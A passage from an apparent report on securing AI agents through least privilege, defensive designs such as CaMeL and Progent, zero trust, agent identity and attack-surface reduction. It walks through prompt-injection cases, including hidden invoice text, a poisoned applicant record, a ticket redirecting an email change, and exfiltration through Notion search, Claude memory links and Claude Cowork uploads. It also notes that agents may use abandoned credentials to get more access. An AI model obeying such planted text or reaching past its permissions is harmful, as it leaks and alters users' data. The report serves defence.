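| contracts.write | no | yes | no | refused |

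The agent can check the invoice and propose the payment. It cannot approve the payment for the clerk, who isn't authorised to do so, but it could for a manager. This company keeps agents away from bank details, so the clerk has to update those personally. The request doesn't require email, so the agent has no access to it, and a planted instruction to send the contract to a competitor would fail. The same rule would have stopped the patching agent from deleting firewall logs for an employee outside the IT group, provided the software could identify who was behind the request.

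The example also shows why G − N is not quite enough as a definition of excess. Paying the bill needs payments.approve, but that permission is still excess because the clerk had no authority to confer it. *SkillScope* covers both kinds of excess by counting an action as over-privileged if it is unnecessary for the task or goes beyond the authority that the user's request conveys.

When a manager gives the same instruction, payments.approve passes all three tests. Noyan notes that an attacker can wait for a task from a highly privileged user, such as this one. Limiting the permission to one invoice, one amount and one account helps, unless those values come from a document the attacker wrote.

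Noyan tested a similar rule on a fictional company with six departments. The software grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a model predicts that the task needs it, and no company policy forbids the combination. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the task predictions raised this to 84.4%. Most of the reduction therefore came from limiting permissions to what the task needs, which companies have rarely been able to do for human staff.

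However, the predictions were often wrong. A small model trained for the purpose granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of the 100 test tasks and withheld necessary ones in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, granted unnecessary permissions in 42% and withheld necessary ones in 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met that threshold. The 84.4% figure is also too favourable, because it counts permissions that the software removed by mistake.

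### Six ways to build the limits in

Ordinary software has to enforce the limits on an AI system, because injected text may override a limit that exists only in the system prompt. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

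| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Little, since no outside data returns to the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the wording of an email that was already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return something simple, such as yes or no | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
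| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt a value that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the content that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the reply that follows |

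Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately give up generality in their six design patterns. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which useful agents can. They support the patterns with ten case studies rather than benchmark scores. An email and calendar assistant could use three of the patterns, but a software engineering agent could use only one, the dual LLM. The limited choice for software engineering agents is a real gap because coding agents are among the most popular kinds.

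### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works and test it. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program. For the printing supplier's invoice, a simplified version might read:

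```
address = supplier_list("printing supplier")
invoice = search_mail(sender=address, latest=True)
number  = reading_model("Find the invoice number", invoice)
date    = payment_date(number)
send_email(to=address, body=date)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It sends the text of the invoice to a second model, which has no tools and returns only the number. The planning model never receives the invoice, so the line in tiny white type about the finance director's messages cannot add a step to the program. Outside data can determine which of a program's existing branches runs, but it cannot create a new one.

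An attacker could still interfere with the data by hiding text that makes the reading model return the number of a rival's invoice. The agent would then send the supplier the rival's payment date. To prevent this, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and which other values it depends on, and the interpreter checks this record against a security policy before every tool call. A policy that forbids emailing private data to anyone without the right to read it would block the message about the rival.

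*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises Python for features that make programs hard to analyse before they run, such as types that can change and errors that alter the order of execution. It argues that these features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office, banking, Slack and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. In their version, an orchestrator divides each task among specialist agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, but the effect varied widely by model. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as proof of immunity, because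 attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model that researchers have tested at scale.

CaMeL also made agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it cut task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. This is partly because the planning model has to write code for results it has not received, so someone must first document exactly what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to do this before CaMeL performed reasonably.

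The few attacks that got through all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, data leaks even though every agent runs CaMeL correctly. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records, one of which contains an instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator treats the records as data, but pastes the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent treats everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it plans an extra email to the outside address.

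Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. These experiments used no security policies, so they test CaMeL's fixed plans but not its tracking of where data came from.

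### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent lets the agent plan as it goes but restricts the tool calls it can make. Its policies are lists of rules about tools and the values passed to them. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent checks every call, applies rules that forbid before rules that allow, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent why so the agent can try another way.

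A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives. As the task proceeds, the model can propose changes. A second program, called an SMT solver, works out whether any tool call exists that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

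A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. In the example of Alice's to-do list, permission to read other emails and post to Slack is an expansion, while restricting the messages to one recipient is a narrowing. If the injected email leads the model to propose permission to forward the inbox, the solver classifies that as an expansion too, and someone can refuse it. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

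In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. But these tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the low figures reflect how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. With no updates to the first policy, it was 2.5%.

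Outside testing partly supports these results. Ma and colleagues used a language model to repeatedly rewrite injections to get past five defences that had almost completely stopped the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Only Progent remained effective. PIGuard, a filter, went from blocking every attack to letting 28% succeed.

Progent does not track where data came from, so a permitted message to Alice can contain anything. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as hotel reviews written to make a travel agent prefer one hotel. No form of least privilege can stop these attacks, because the agent must be allowed to choose a hotel to do its task.

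### Do useful agents need broad access?

People want agents partly for jobs whose steps nobody can predict, and such jobs seem to need broad access. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection to least privilege. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, so a defence can score well on AgentDojo simply by holding the agent to its first plan. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

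Some of the best defences on AgentDojo did badly there. With CaMeL, none of the four main models completed any tasks. With Progent, they completed 3% to 25%, compared with 10% to 60% without a defence. Li and colleagues blame CaMeL's fixed program and the difficulty of writing accurate Progent policies for larger sets of tools. Errors in those policies built up over long tasks until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool.

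| Design | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo, average of five | 12.9% to 0.2% | lower, by an amount that varies between models |
| CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, average of five | no attacks | down 21.6 points |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | about the same |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% to 3.9% | about the same |
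| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% to 0% | 53.3% to 0% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% to 1.7% | 53.3% to 6.7% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% to 0.8% | 53.3% to 30.0% |

The set-up may explain some of the loss. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran Progent on AgentDyn with policy updates switched off, which is the default in the released software. If Li and colleagues kept the same default, they tested Progent without the feature meant to handle changing plans. They also told agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, which made the benchmark run smoothly, although real users can answer questions.

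DRIFT, a 2025 design, shows that an agent can remain useful with restricted access. It also plans ahead, but adds a checker that can let the agent depart from the plan. All four models kept more than half of their undefended task success, and attacks succeeded between 0.8% and 5.9% of the time. That is still a large loss of task success. But the undefended GPT-4o agent completed only about half its tasks and carried out the attacker's instructions in more than a third of the attacks, and few companies would give an employee with that record access to the payment system.

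The performance loss may also shrink as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL reduced the performance of the two strongest models much less than it did on average, presumably because they write better programs. AgentDyn's main results come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may overstate the loss the same designs would cause today.

Parkinson and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that an agent may need broad access over a week but not all at once. Their proposal, elastic least privilege, starts an agent with a small set of permissions and lets it borrow more for a short time, within limits its owner has set. Each loan is deducted from a budget that refills gradually. The deduction rises with the power of the permission, with repeated requests, and as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If the forbidden combination has three elements,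 the deduction is multiplied by 1.5 when one is present and by 3 when two are, and the agent cannot get the third however much budget it has left. The agent can see the deduction for each option and give back permissions it no longer needs. The proposal is so far a concept with a worked example, and nobody has shown that agents would use the budget sensibly.

The objection is weak for the procurement agent, because companies already know the steps for paying an invoice and divide them among staff. It is much stronger for a research assistant or a coding agent that has to work out what is wrong before anyone can say what it needs. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data, which amounts to conceding that least privilege cannot yet make more ambitious uses safe.

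### What if the rules are wrong?

Writing a policy for every task by hand would take longer than doing many of the tasks, so designs like Progent have a model write the policies. That model can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it restricts. Noyan's error rates show that these mistakes are common even for short, clearly worded tasks in a company with only 15 permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile text in a tool's results may cause Progent's updates to loosen the limits. The solver makes such a loosening visible, which helps only if someone rejects the change.

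Hand-written policies are also error-prone, according to the same critique, so it is fair to compare a flawed task policy with what people would actually write. The usual alternative is a fixed set of credentials for everything the job might involve, and a policy that is too broad in a quarter of tasks is still a large improvement on that. A policy that is too narrow is more of a problem in practice, because users who are repeatedly refused will ask for wider access or switch the software off.

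The safety of model-written rules also depends on what the model reads when it writes them. Progent's first policy depends only on the user's request, so text planted in a document cannot influence it, but a user can still paste in something harmful or word a request vaguely. PAuth, a newer design that derives limits from the wording of the task, has the same weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may call for more than the user intended. CaMeLoT, which Zhu and Wang describe, checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs, using rules about the order of actions. This can catch a bad plan, but someone still has to write the rules.

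The most practical reply is to have people write the few rules that should hold for every task, and let a model write the rest. Progent supports this with general policies that a task policy cannot override. The procurement company could forbid its agent from ever approving payments or editing contracts, and let the model decide which invoices the agent may open today. On ASB, Shi and colleagues reduced attack success to zero by adding rules written by people who knew which tools were trustworthy. With such rules in place, a faulty task policy cannot give the agent more access than those rules allow.

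## What does zero trust require when AI agents act for people?

To allow an action only when the user, the agent and the task all permit it, software must identify the user and agent behind each tool call. Zero trust is largely a method of doing this and refusing the call if a check fails. It helps less with the task, because a service can verify who wants access much more easily than why they want it.

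### The tenets and the path of a request

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets of zero trust, which they describe as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, wherever on the network it comes from.
3. Grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
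4. Decide access by a policy that responds to current conditions, such as the requester's identity, device and recent behaviour.
5. Monitor the security of every device and program that connects.
6. Authenticate and authorise strictly before allowing access, and keep re-evaluating afterwards.
7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policy.

NIST calls anything that requests access a "subject", including applications and other non-human entities, so the tenets apply to a company's own agents. They do not apply to anonymous visitors, because an online shop cannot impose its internal policies on a stranger's shopping agent.

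Suppose a support worker asks an agent to find out why a customer paid twice in June. The agent reads the customer's ticket, and the model proposes a tool call to retrieve the customer's June payments from the billing database. Under NIST's architecture, the call first reaches a policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the database, which forwards it to the policy decision point.

NIST divides the policy decision point in two. A policy engine decides whether to allow each request and logs the decision. If the engine allows the request, a policy administrator issues a credential for the session and signals the gateway to open the connection, which the administrator can later close. These components communicate over a separate control network that neither the agent nor the database can reach directly, which helps keep the agent from changing its own permissions.

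The policy engine draws on five kinds of information. The second column applies them to the billing example.

| Information | What the engine could check |
|---|---|
| The request | Which tool the agent is calling, for which customer, and from which version of its software |
| Records of users and agents | Whether the company has approved this agent, whom it is acting for, and what each of them may do |
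| Records of devices and software | Whether the host has the latest patches and the agent's code is unaltered |
| The resource's own requirements | Whether an open ticket concerns this customer |
| Threat intelligence | Whether anyone has reported a new flaw in a component the agent uses |

A company can require a request to meet every condition, or it can combine the conditions into a weighted score and set a threshold. A score allows partial access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. It also lets a strong login compensate for a suspicious request, which seems unwise for an agent that can move money.

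The engine can evaluate each request separately or take the requester's history into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. A system that tracks history can raise an alert when the employee opens more than 100 in a day, even if each request looks legitimate on its own. A normal range is harder to set for an agent, which might legitimately read 30 records for one task and 3,000 for the next.

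For the billing lookup, the log should record the worker's request, the ticket, the agent, the tool call with its values, and the engine's decision, so that someone can reconstruct what happened. Kotz writes that two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, have asked NIST for records that separate what a person intended from what an agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

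### Cached approvals and poorly separated agents

Checking every call takes time and makes the business depend on the policy decision point. Rose and colleagues warn that if a hosting company accidentally takes the policy engine offline, an entire organisation could stop working. Developers can reduce both problems by checking an agent's rights once and remembering the result, but Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this shortcut in 1975.

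The joint guidance illustrates the danger with a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer support tickets and uses other software to retrieve account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on cached approvals, the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check each time. This agent is poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them, obtains data and manipulates payments.

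Repeating the check would not necessarily have helped. If the policy engine checks only whether the support agent may manage accounts, the result is the same at noon as at start-up, because the company gave the agent that right. A new check is useful when it includes something that may have changed or that differs between requests. For example, the security team may have withdrawn the component's access since the morning, or the customer whose account the agent is trying to change may have no open ticket.

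A separate failure let the attacker move to billing and refunds. The company trusted its agents because they ran in the same environment, much as companies once trusted office computers because they were inside the network perimeter. One remedy is micro-segmentation, which places a gateway in front of each resource or small group of related resources. The support agent would then need separate approval for each request to the refund agent.

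A single gateway for a larger group suits older systems that cannot work with a gateway of their own. But anyone who gets past it may be able to see resources in the group that they have no right to use. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and controlling what passes between agents. A company might let the support agent send the refund agent only a ticket number, and have the refund agent look up the amount itself.

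### An identity for each agent

A service can apply different rules to different agents only if it can tell them apart. The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. If a company runs 20 support agents on one shared key, it cannot cut off a compromised agent without stopping the other 19, and its logs show the same name for all 20.

The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles, and having services refuse any agent or key that is not in it. The company has to compare the registry periodically with the agents it is running, because an entry for an agent it no longer uses is still a working identity, and nobody is monitoring it.

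When an agent connects to a tool, each should prove its identity to the other. On an ordinary secure website, only the site has to present a certificate. With mutual transport layer security (mutual TLS), the agent presents one too, which protects each from an impostor. Mutual TLS does not protect a developer who picks a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate one, because the malicious tool's certificate may be genuine.

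After connecting, an agent usually shows an access token, which grants particular permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that anyone who obtains a bearer token can use it, because the token does not prove who is presenting it. Developers can give tokens short lifetimes and also use Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which makes the sender prove that it holds a matching private key, so a token copied from a log file is useless on its own. The agencies go further and recommend a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

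Attestation adds evidence that the agent is running the code its owner expects. Typically, trusted software or hardware measures the program and signs the result, and a service compares that measurement with the one expected for the approved version. This can reveal that an attacker has replaced the agent's program, but it cannot detect a prompt injection, because an injection changes only the text the model reads.

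Many organisations are a long way from this. According to NIST, people commonly share their own passwords with agents, and developers give agents long-lived keys that often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents on laptops often run under the user's account, so they can do whatever the user can, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the user or the agent deleted a file. NIST based this on public comments and discussions with people in the field, and gives no figures, so it is unclear how many organisations have these habits.

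Abandoned credentials are more dangerous with agents than with most software, because an agent that is refused access may look for another way to finish the job, while an ordinary script stops. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access.

### Recording both the person and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without having the person's password. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, described an extension through which a program can trade one token for another, and distinguished two ways of acting for someone. With impersonation, the agent is indistinguishable from the support worker within the rights that the token covers. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token can name both of them. A simplified token for the billing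 lookup might contain:

```
{
  "sub":   "worker@example.com",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent-7" },
  "aud":   "billing-database",
  "scope": "payments:read",
  "exp":   "14:06"
}
```

The first line identifies the worker, and the "actor" field on the second line identifies the agent. The remaining lines limit the token to one service, one kind of access and a few minutes. The billing database can now refuse any request that exceeds either the worker's or the agent's permissions, and the log can record both names.

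However, the standard does not require tokens to name both. The authorisation server, which issues the tokens, can decide whether they do, and the standard also allows impersonation. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have logs that attribute everything an agent did to a member of staff.

Suppose the support agent starts a sub-agent to compare a year's payments. The support agent can arrange for the sub-agent to receive a narrower token that works only for that customer's records. In an example by Jones, a token obtained this way lasts one minute. The sub-agent becomes the current actor, and the token's actor field can also list the support agent as an earlier actor.

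The exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one. If the company revokes the support agent's token at 14:01, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. This hardly matters if the sub-agent's token lasts one minute, but if it lasts all day, the company could shut down a compromised agent while its sub-agents keep running with the same access.

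The list of earlier actors is also weaker evidence than it looks. Under the 2020 standard, these names "remain informational only", according to a draft submitted to the IETF, the organisation behind many internet standards. The draft adds that token exchange does not define how to preserve and validate the whole path. A company can keep its own record of grants, but there is no common format that another company's billing service could rely on.

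*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats to fill the gap. In some, each service can see the full chain of actors, and in others only part of it or only the current actor. Some formats only declare the chain, while others provide cryptographic evidence for it. Showing every service the full chain makes an investigation easier but reveals to outside companies how an organisation's agents work together. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents acting for people across organisations. Both proposals are working drafts, not approved standards.

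### What the standards cover so far

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI systems to discover and use outside tools and data. Its rules therefore affect how much of this identity work reaches ordinary deployments. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. When a deployment uses these rules over the web, the agent's software must send a token with every request. The tool's server must check that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

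This restriction protects against a confused deputy. A calendar server that receives a token for calendars cannot use it to access the billing database. The protection works only if the authorisation server can bind tokens to a particular destination, as the Model Context Protocol's security requirements (2026) acknowledge.

If a tool's server checks only that each request carries a token that is genuine, unexpired and broad enough for the request, it is relying on a decision that the authorisation server made earlier. That approval in effect lasts until the token expires. To meet the agencies' recommendation of a policy decision for each request, a company has to add a policy engine, or use tokens so short-lived that relying on the earlier decision makes little difference.

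The MCP rules also allow an agent's permissions to build up. If a tool's server refuses a call because the token is too narrow, it can reply with the permissions the call needs. The agent's software should then request a new token that covers those permissions and all the ones it asked for before. This avoids repeated interruptions, but an agent that needed to change one file in the morning may still be able to change files in the afternoon. The protocol's default therefore works against the agencies' advice on withdrawing extra rights.

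Authorisation in MCP is optional. Tools that run on the user's own computer and exchange data directly with the agent should not follow MCP's authorisation rules, but should take their credentials from the computer's environment instead. This is convenient for developers, but NIST finds static keys in local files in this kind of setup.

NIST is planning more detailed help. In the February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on AI agents, using commercially available products. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities. They also ask readers basic questions, including how to apply zero trust to agents, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's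 actions, and whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task.

The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where the owner has the most control. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it will not at first help a bank or shop dealing with its customers' agents. NIST's later article says that businesses may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a person, especially when the customer has given it a password. Standards groups' work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity is at an early stage.

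*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre that runs the project, has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It now takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. In November 2026, the demonstration was still at the planning stage.

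In January 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a primer on implementing zero trust and a guideline for the discovery phase. The joint guidance on agents recommends both as further reading but does not explain how to adapt them to agents. For now, organisations have to work out for themselves how to combine the NSA's general steps with the joint guidance's advice on agent identity.

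### When a genuine agent follows an attacker's instructions

Suppose the support ticket about the double payment ends with an instruction to change the email address on account 5520, which belongs to someone else. The model follows the instruction and proposes the tool call. The agent has a valid certificate and is listed in the registry, and attestation confirms that its code is unaltered. Its token correctly names the support worker and the agent, and both are allowed to change email addresses because customers often ask for this. Every identity check passes, so the change goes through and the attacker can reset the password on account 5520.

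Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent in this way. They also noted that agents may face weaker login requirements than people, such as a single key instead of two kinds of proof. Better credentials would make agents harder to impersonate, but they wouldn't prevent trickery, because a tricked agent still has valid credentials.

Zero trust still limits what the attacker can do. The support agent cannot issue a refund if its token does not cover refunds, and the log records which agent changed the email address and for whom it was working. SpruceID, a company that sells identity technology, argues that developers should expect some injections to succeed and contain them by limiting each agent's capabilities, monitoring agents and reliably attributing their actions. The argument is sound, though it also suits the company's products. Even with these measures,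 someone may lose account 5520 before anyone reads the log.

Monitoring for unusual behaviour would catch an attacker who used the agent to change 500 addresses in an hour, but it would probably miss a single change because that looks like routine work.

Asking the support worker to approve the change might work, especially if the request showed that account 5520 belonged to a different customer. But NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading. Criminals already exploit this habit by sending login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Some AI companies are working on having a person approve the agent's plan before it starts, which would replace many requests with one.

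### Checking the purpose of a request and the origin of its data

A policy engine could also consider an agent's reason for requesting access. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions. The simplest method is for the agent to attach a reason to each tool call, but this offers little protection against prompt injection. The model that read the ticket would also write the reason, and could accurately cite the ticket's request for a new email address.

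It is safer to take the purpose from the support worker's request before the agent reads any outside text. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised instructions and integrity checks on task definitions, which would stop the agent or an attacker from altering the purpose later. The policy engine could then compare each tool call with the signed task. If the task is to find out why one customer paid twice, the engine would refuse a call to change another customer's email address, because the task does not require it.

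A signature proves that nobody has altered the task, but not that a particular action fits it. To check the fit, either a person has to write rules for each kind of task or a model has to compare the action with the task. Noyan's experiments showed how often models misjudge what a task needs. Purpose checks are also weak when the request is vague. If the worker had told the agent to deal with the ticket, changing the email address could count as part of the job.

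Checking where data came from can help in that case. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of users' prompts and other input so that policies can depend on it. A company could let a customer's ticket supply details only for that customer's account. The number 5520 came from a ticket about a different account, so the policy engine would refuse the change however vaguely the worker had worded the request.

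CaMeL already tracks data in this way inside an agent. Under zero trust, the record of origins would have to accompany the tool call to a policy engine outside the agent and stay intact through each transfer to a sub-agent or another company. Attestation would be more useful here than against injection alone, because the engine would depend on the software around the model to keep the record accurately. OAuth's actor field identifies who is acting but doesn't record where the values in a request came from.

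The rules would need to be fairly specific. Almost everything a support agent does depends on text from customers, so a policy that blocked every action influenced by a ticket would also block the agent's legitimate work. The rule about account numbers is practical because the company can state exactly which values a customer may supply. A rule for free-text replies is much harder to write, because a reply may draw on the ticket, the payment history and an internal manual.

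Origin checks are the better defence against planted instructions when a request is vague, but they do not catch the agent's own mistakes. If the agent tried to fix the double payment by deleting one of the customer's invoices, an origin check might allow it, since the invoice number came from the company's own database. A purpose check could still block the deletion, because the worker asked only for an explanation.

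## How can the attack surface of an AI deployment be reduced?

The support agent was able to change the email address on account 5520 because it had a tool for changing email addresses. The company could check the purpose and origin of each request to use that tool, or it could remove the tool and leave address changes to staff. The main advantage of reducing the attack surface by removing the tool is that the protection does not depend on anyone correctly judging what a ticket means.

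### Measuring the surface

The measure that Manadhata and Wing developed has separate totals for a system's methods (the functions it offers), its channels (such as network sockets) and its data items. Each method, channel or data item contributes a ratio:

contribution = damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

The privilege a method runs with represents its damage potential, and the access rights a caller needs represent the effort of attacking it. A method that runs with administrator rights and that anyone can call adds a lot to the total, but it adds less if callers have to log in. As with Howard's scores for Windows, a high total indicates exposure but does not prove that the code has many flaws.

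Applied informally, the measure separates a simple chatbot from an agent quite clearly:

| | Chatbot with no tools | Agent with email, web search and a database |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Answer a message | Also search and send email, search the web, query and update records |
| Channels | The chat window | Also the inbox, the web and the database connection |
| Data | The conversation and system prompt | Also the mailbox, web pages and customer records |
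| Damage potential | A false or offensive answer | Stolen records, altered records, emails in the company's name |
| Attacker's effort | Get access to the chat | Send an email or publish a web page |

But the measure fits language models badly, because a model may follow instructions in any text it reads. Every email, web page and database field it reads is therefore a channel, including the "name" field if customers fill it in themselves.

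Access rights also stop being a good guide to how much effort an attack takes. The company may let only logged-in staff query the customer database, but if the agent reads email and can run queries, a stranger's email can trigger a query. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), says in its entry on excessive permissions that whoever manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its loaded tools. Adding email therefore makes the database tool more dangerous, even though the tool itself has not changed. A measure that scores each tool separately and adds up the scores will miss this increase in risk.

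Some tools that appear only to bring data in also send it out. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", collects examples on a blog page, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. In one from September 2025, a PDF contained instructions in white text for an agent in the office software Notion to append a confidential client list to a web address and look the address up with its search tool. The search would have sent the list to the attacker.

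### Deciding what to keep

The simplest way to reduce the attack surface is not to use AI for the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. The office assistant needs a model, a mailbox and a database login to tell the printing supplier when it will be paid. A web page where suppliers enter an invoice number could do the same with one input field and no model to hijack. A page like this won't work for jobs such as sorting complaints, which require understanding free text.

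An organisation also has to find the AI systems it never approved. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), a survey by a company that scans the internet, describes a tool server called "mac-bridge", apparently on someone's personal laptop, that exposed a command line and the clipboard to strangers. A security team can scan its own network in much the same way, because popular programs for running models listen on known ports (11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM) and MCP servers reply to a standard opening request.

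One search for tool servers is not enough, because which servers are reachable can change within days. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 MCP servers on 21 July 2026 and could no longer reach 193 of them three days later. Network scans also miss tool servers that run on a laptop and exchange data directly with the agent, so the team also has to check laptops for configuration files.

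The next step is to remove unneeded tools and data sources from the systems that remain. The GitHub assistant that needed two of its 40 tools could run without the other 38, so developers would only have to set permissions for those two. Removing a data source can be just as valuable. If an assistant is connected to company documents, an attacker who can question it might only have to ask which secret keys the documents mention, so the keys should not be in them. *MCP-38* warns that tools tend to gain permissions as developers add features and keep them after the features are gone, so retiring a feature is a good time to review those permissions.

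The agencies recommend an allow list that covers versions as well as tools. A tool server supplies the descriptions that enter the model's context window, and its operator can change them after a company has approved the tool, a trick known as a "rug pull". Padilla tested for this by requesting each server's list of tools twice and looking for unannounced changes. A company could store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each approved description and block the tool if the hash changes. This does not detect changes to the code behind a remote server's tools, because that code runs on someone else's computer.

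Memory needs limits because it holds private data and can carry a planted instruction into later conversations. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the memories the chatbot Claude keeps about its users. Claude's web tool would not open an address the model had made up, but it would follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by navigating letter by letter. The sequence of links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer to Paul. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since stopped the tool from following such links. An invoice assistant could avoid much of this risk by deleting its notes after each job, since it rarely needs details of the previous supplier.

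### Closing the exits and isolating code

Willison considers outgoing connections the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. The usual method is a list of permitted domains, but this fails if an attacker can collect data at one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could put their own Anthropic key in an injection and make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Salesforce's list of trusted image sources included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data there.

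A useful list must therefore restrict the account as well as the domain, and someone has to maintain it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests with fixed rules instead of relying on a model to recognise an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still make the answers wrong.

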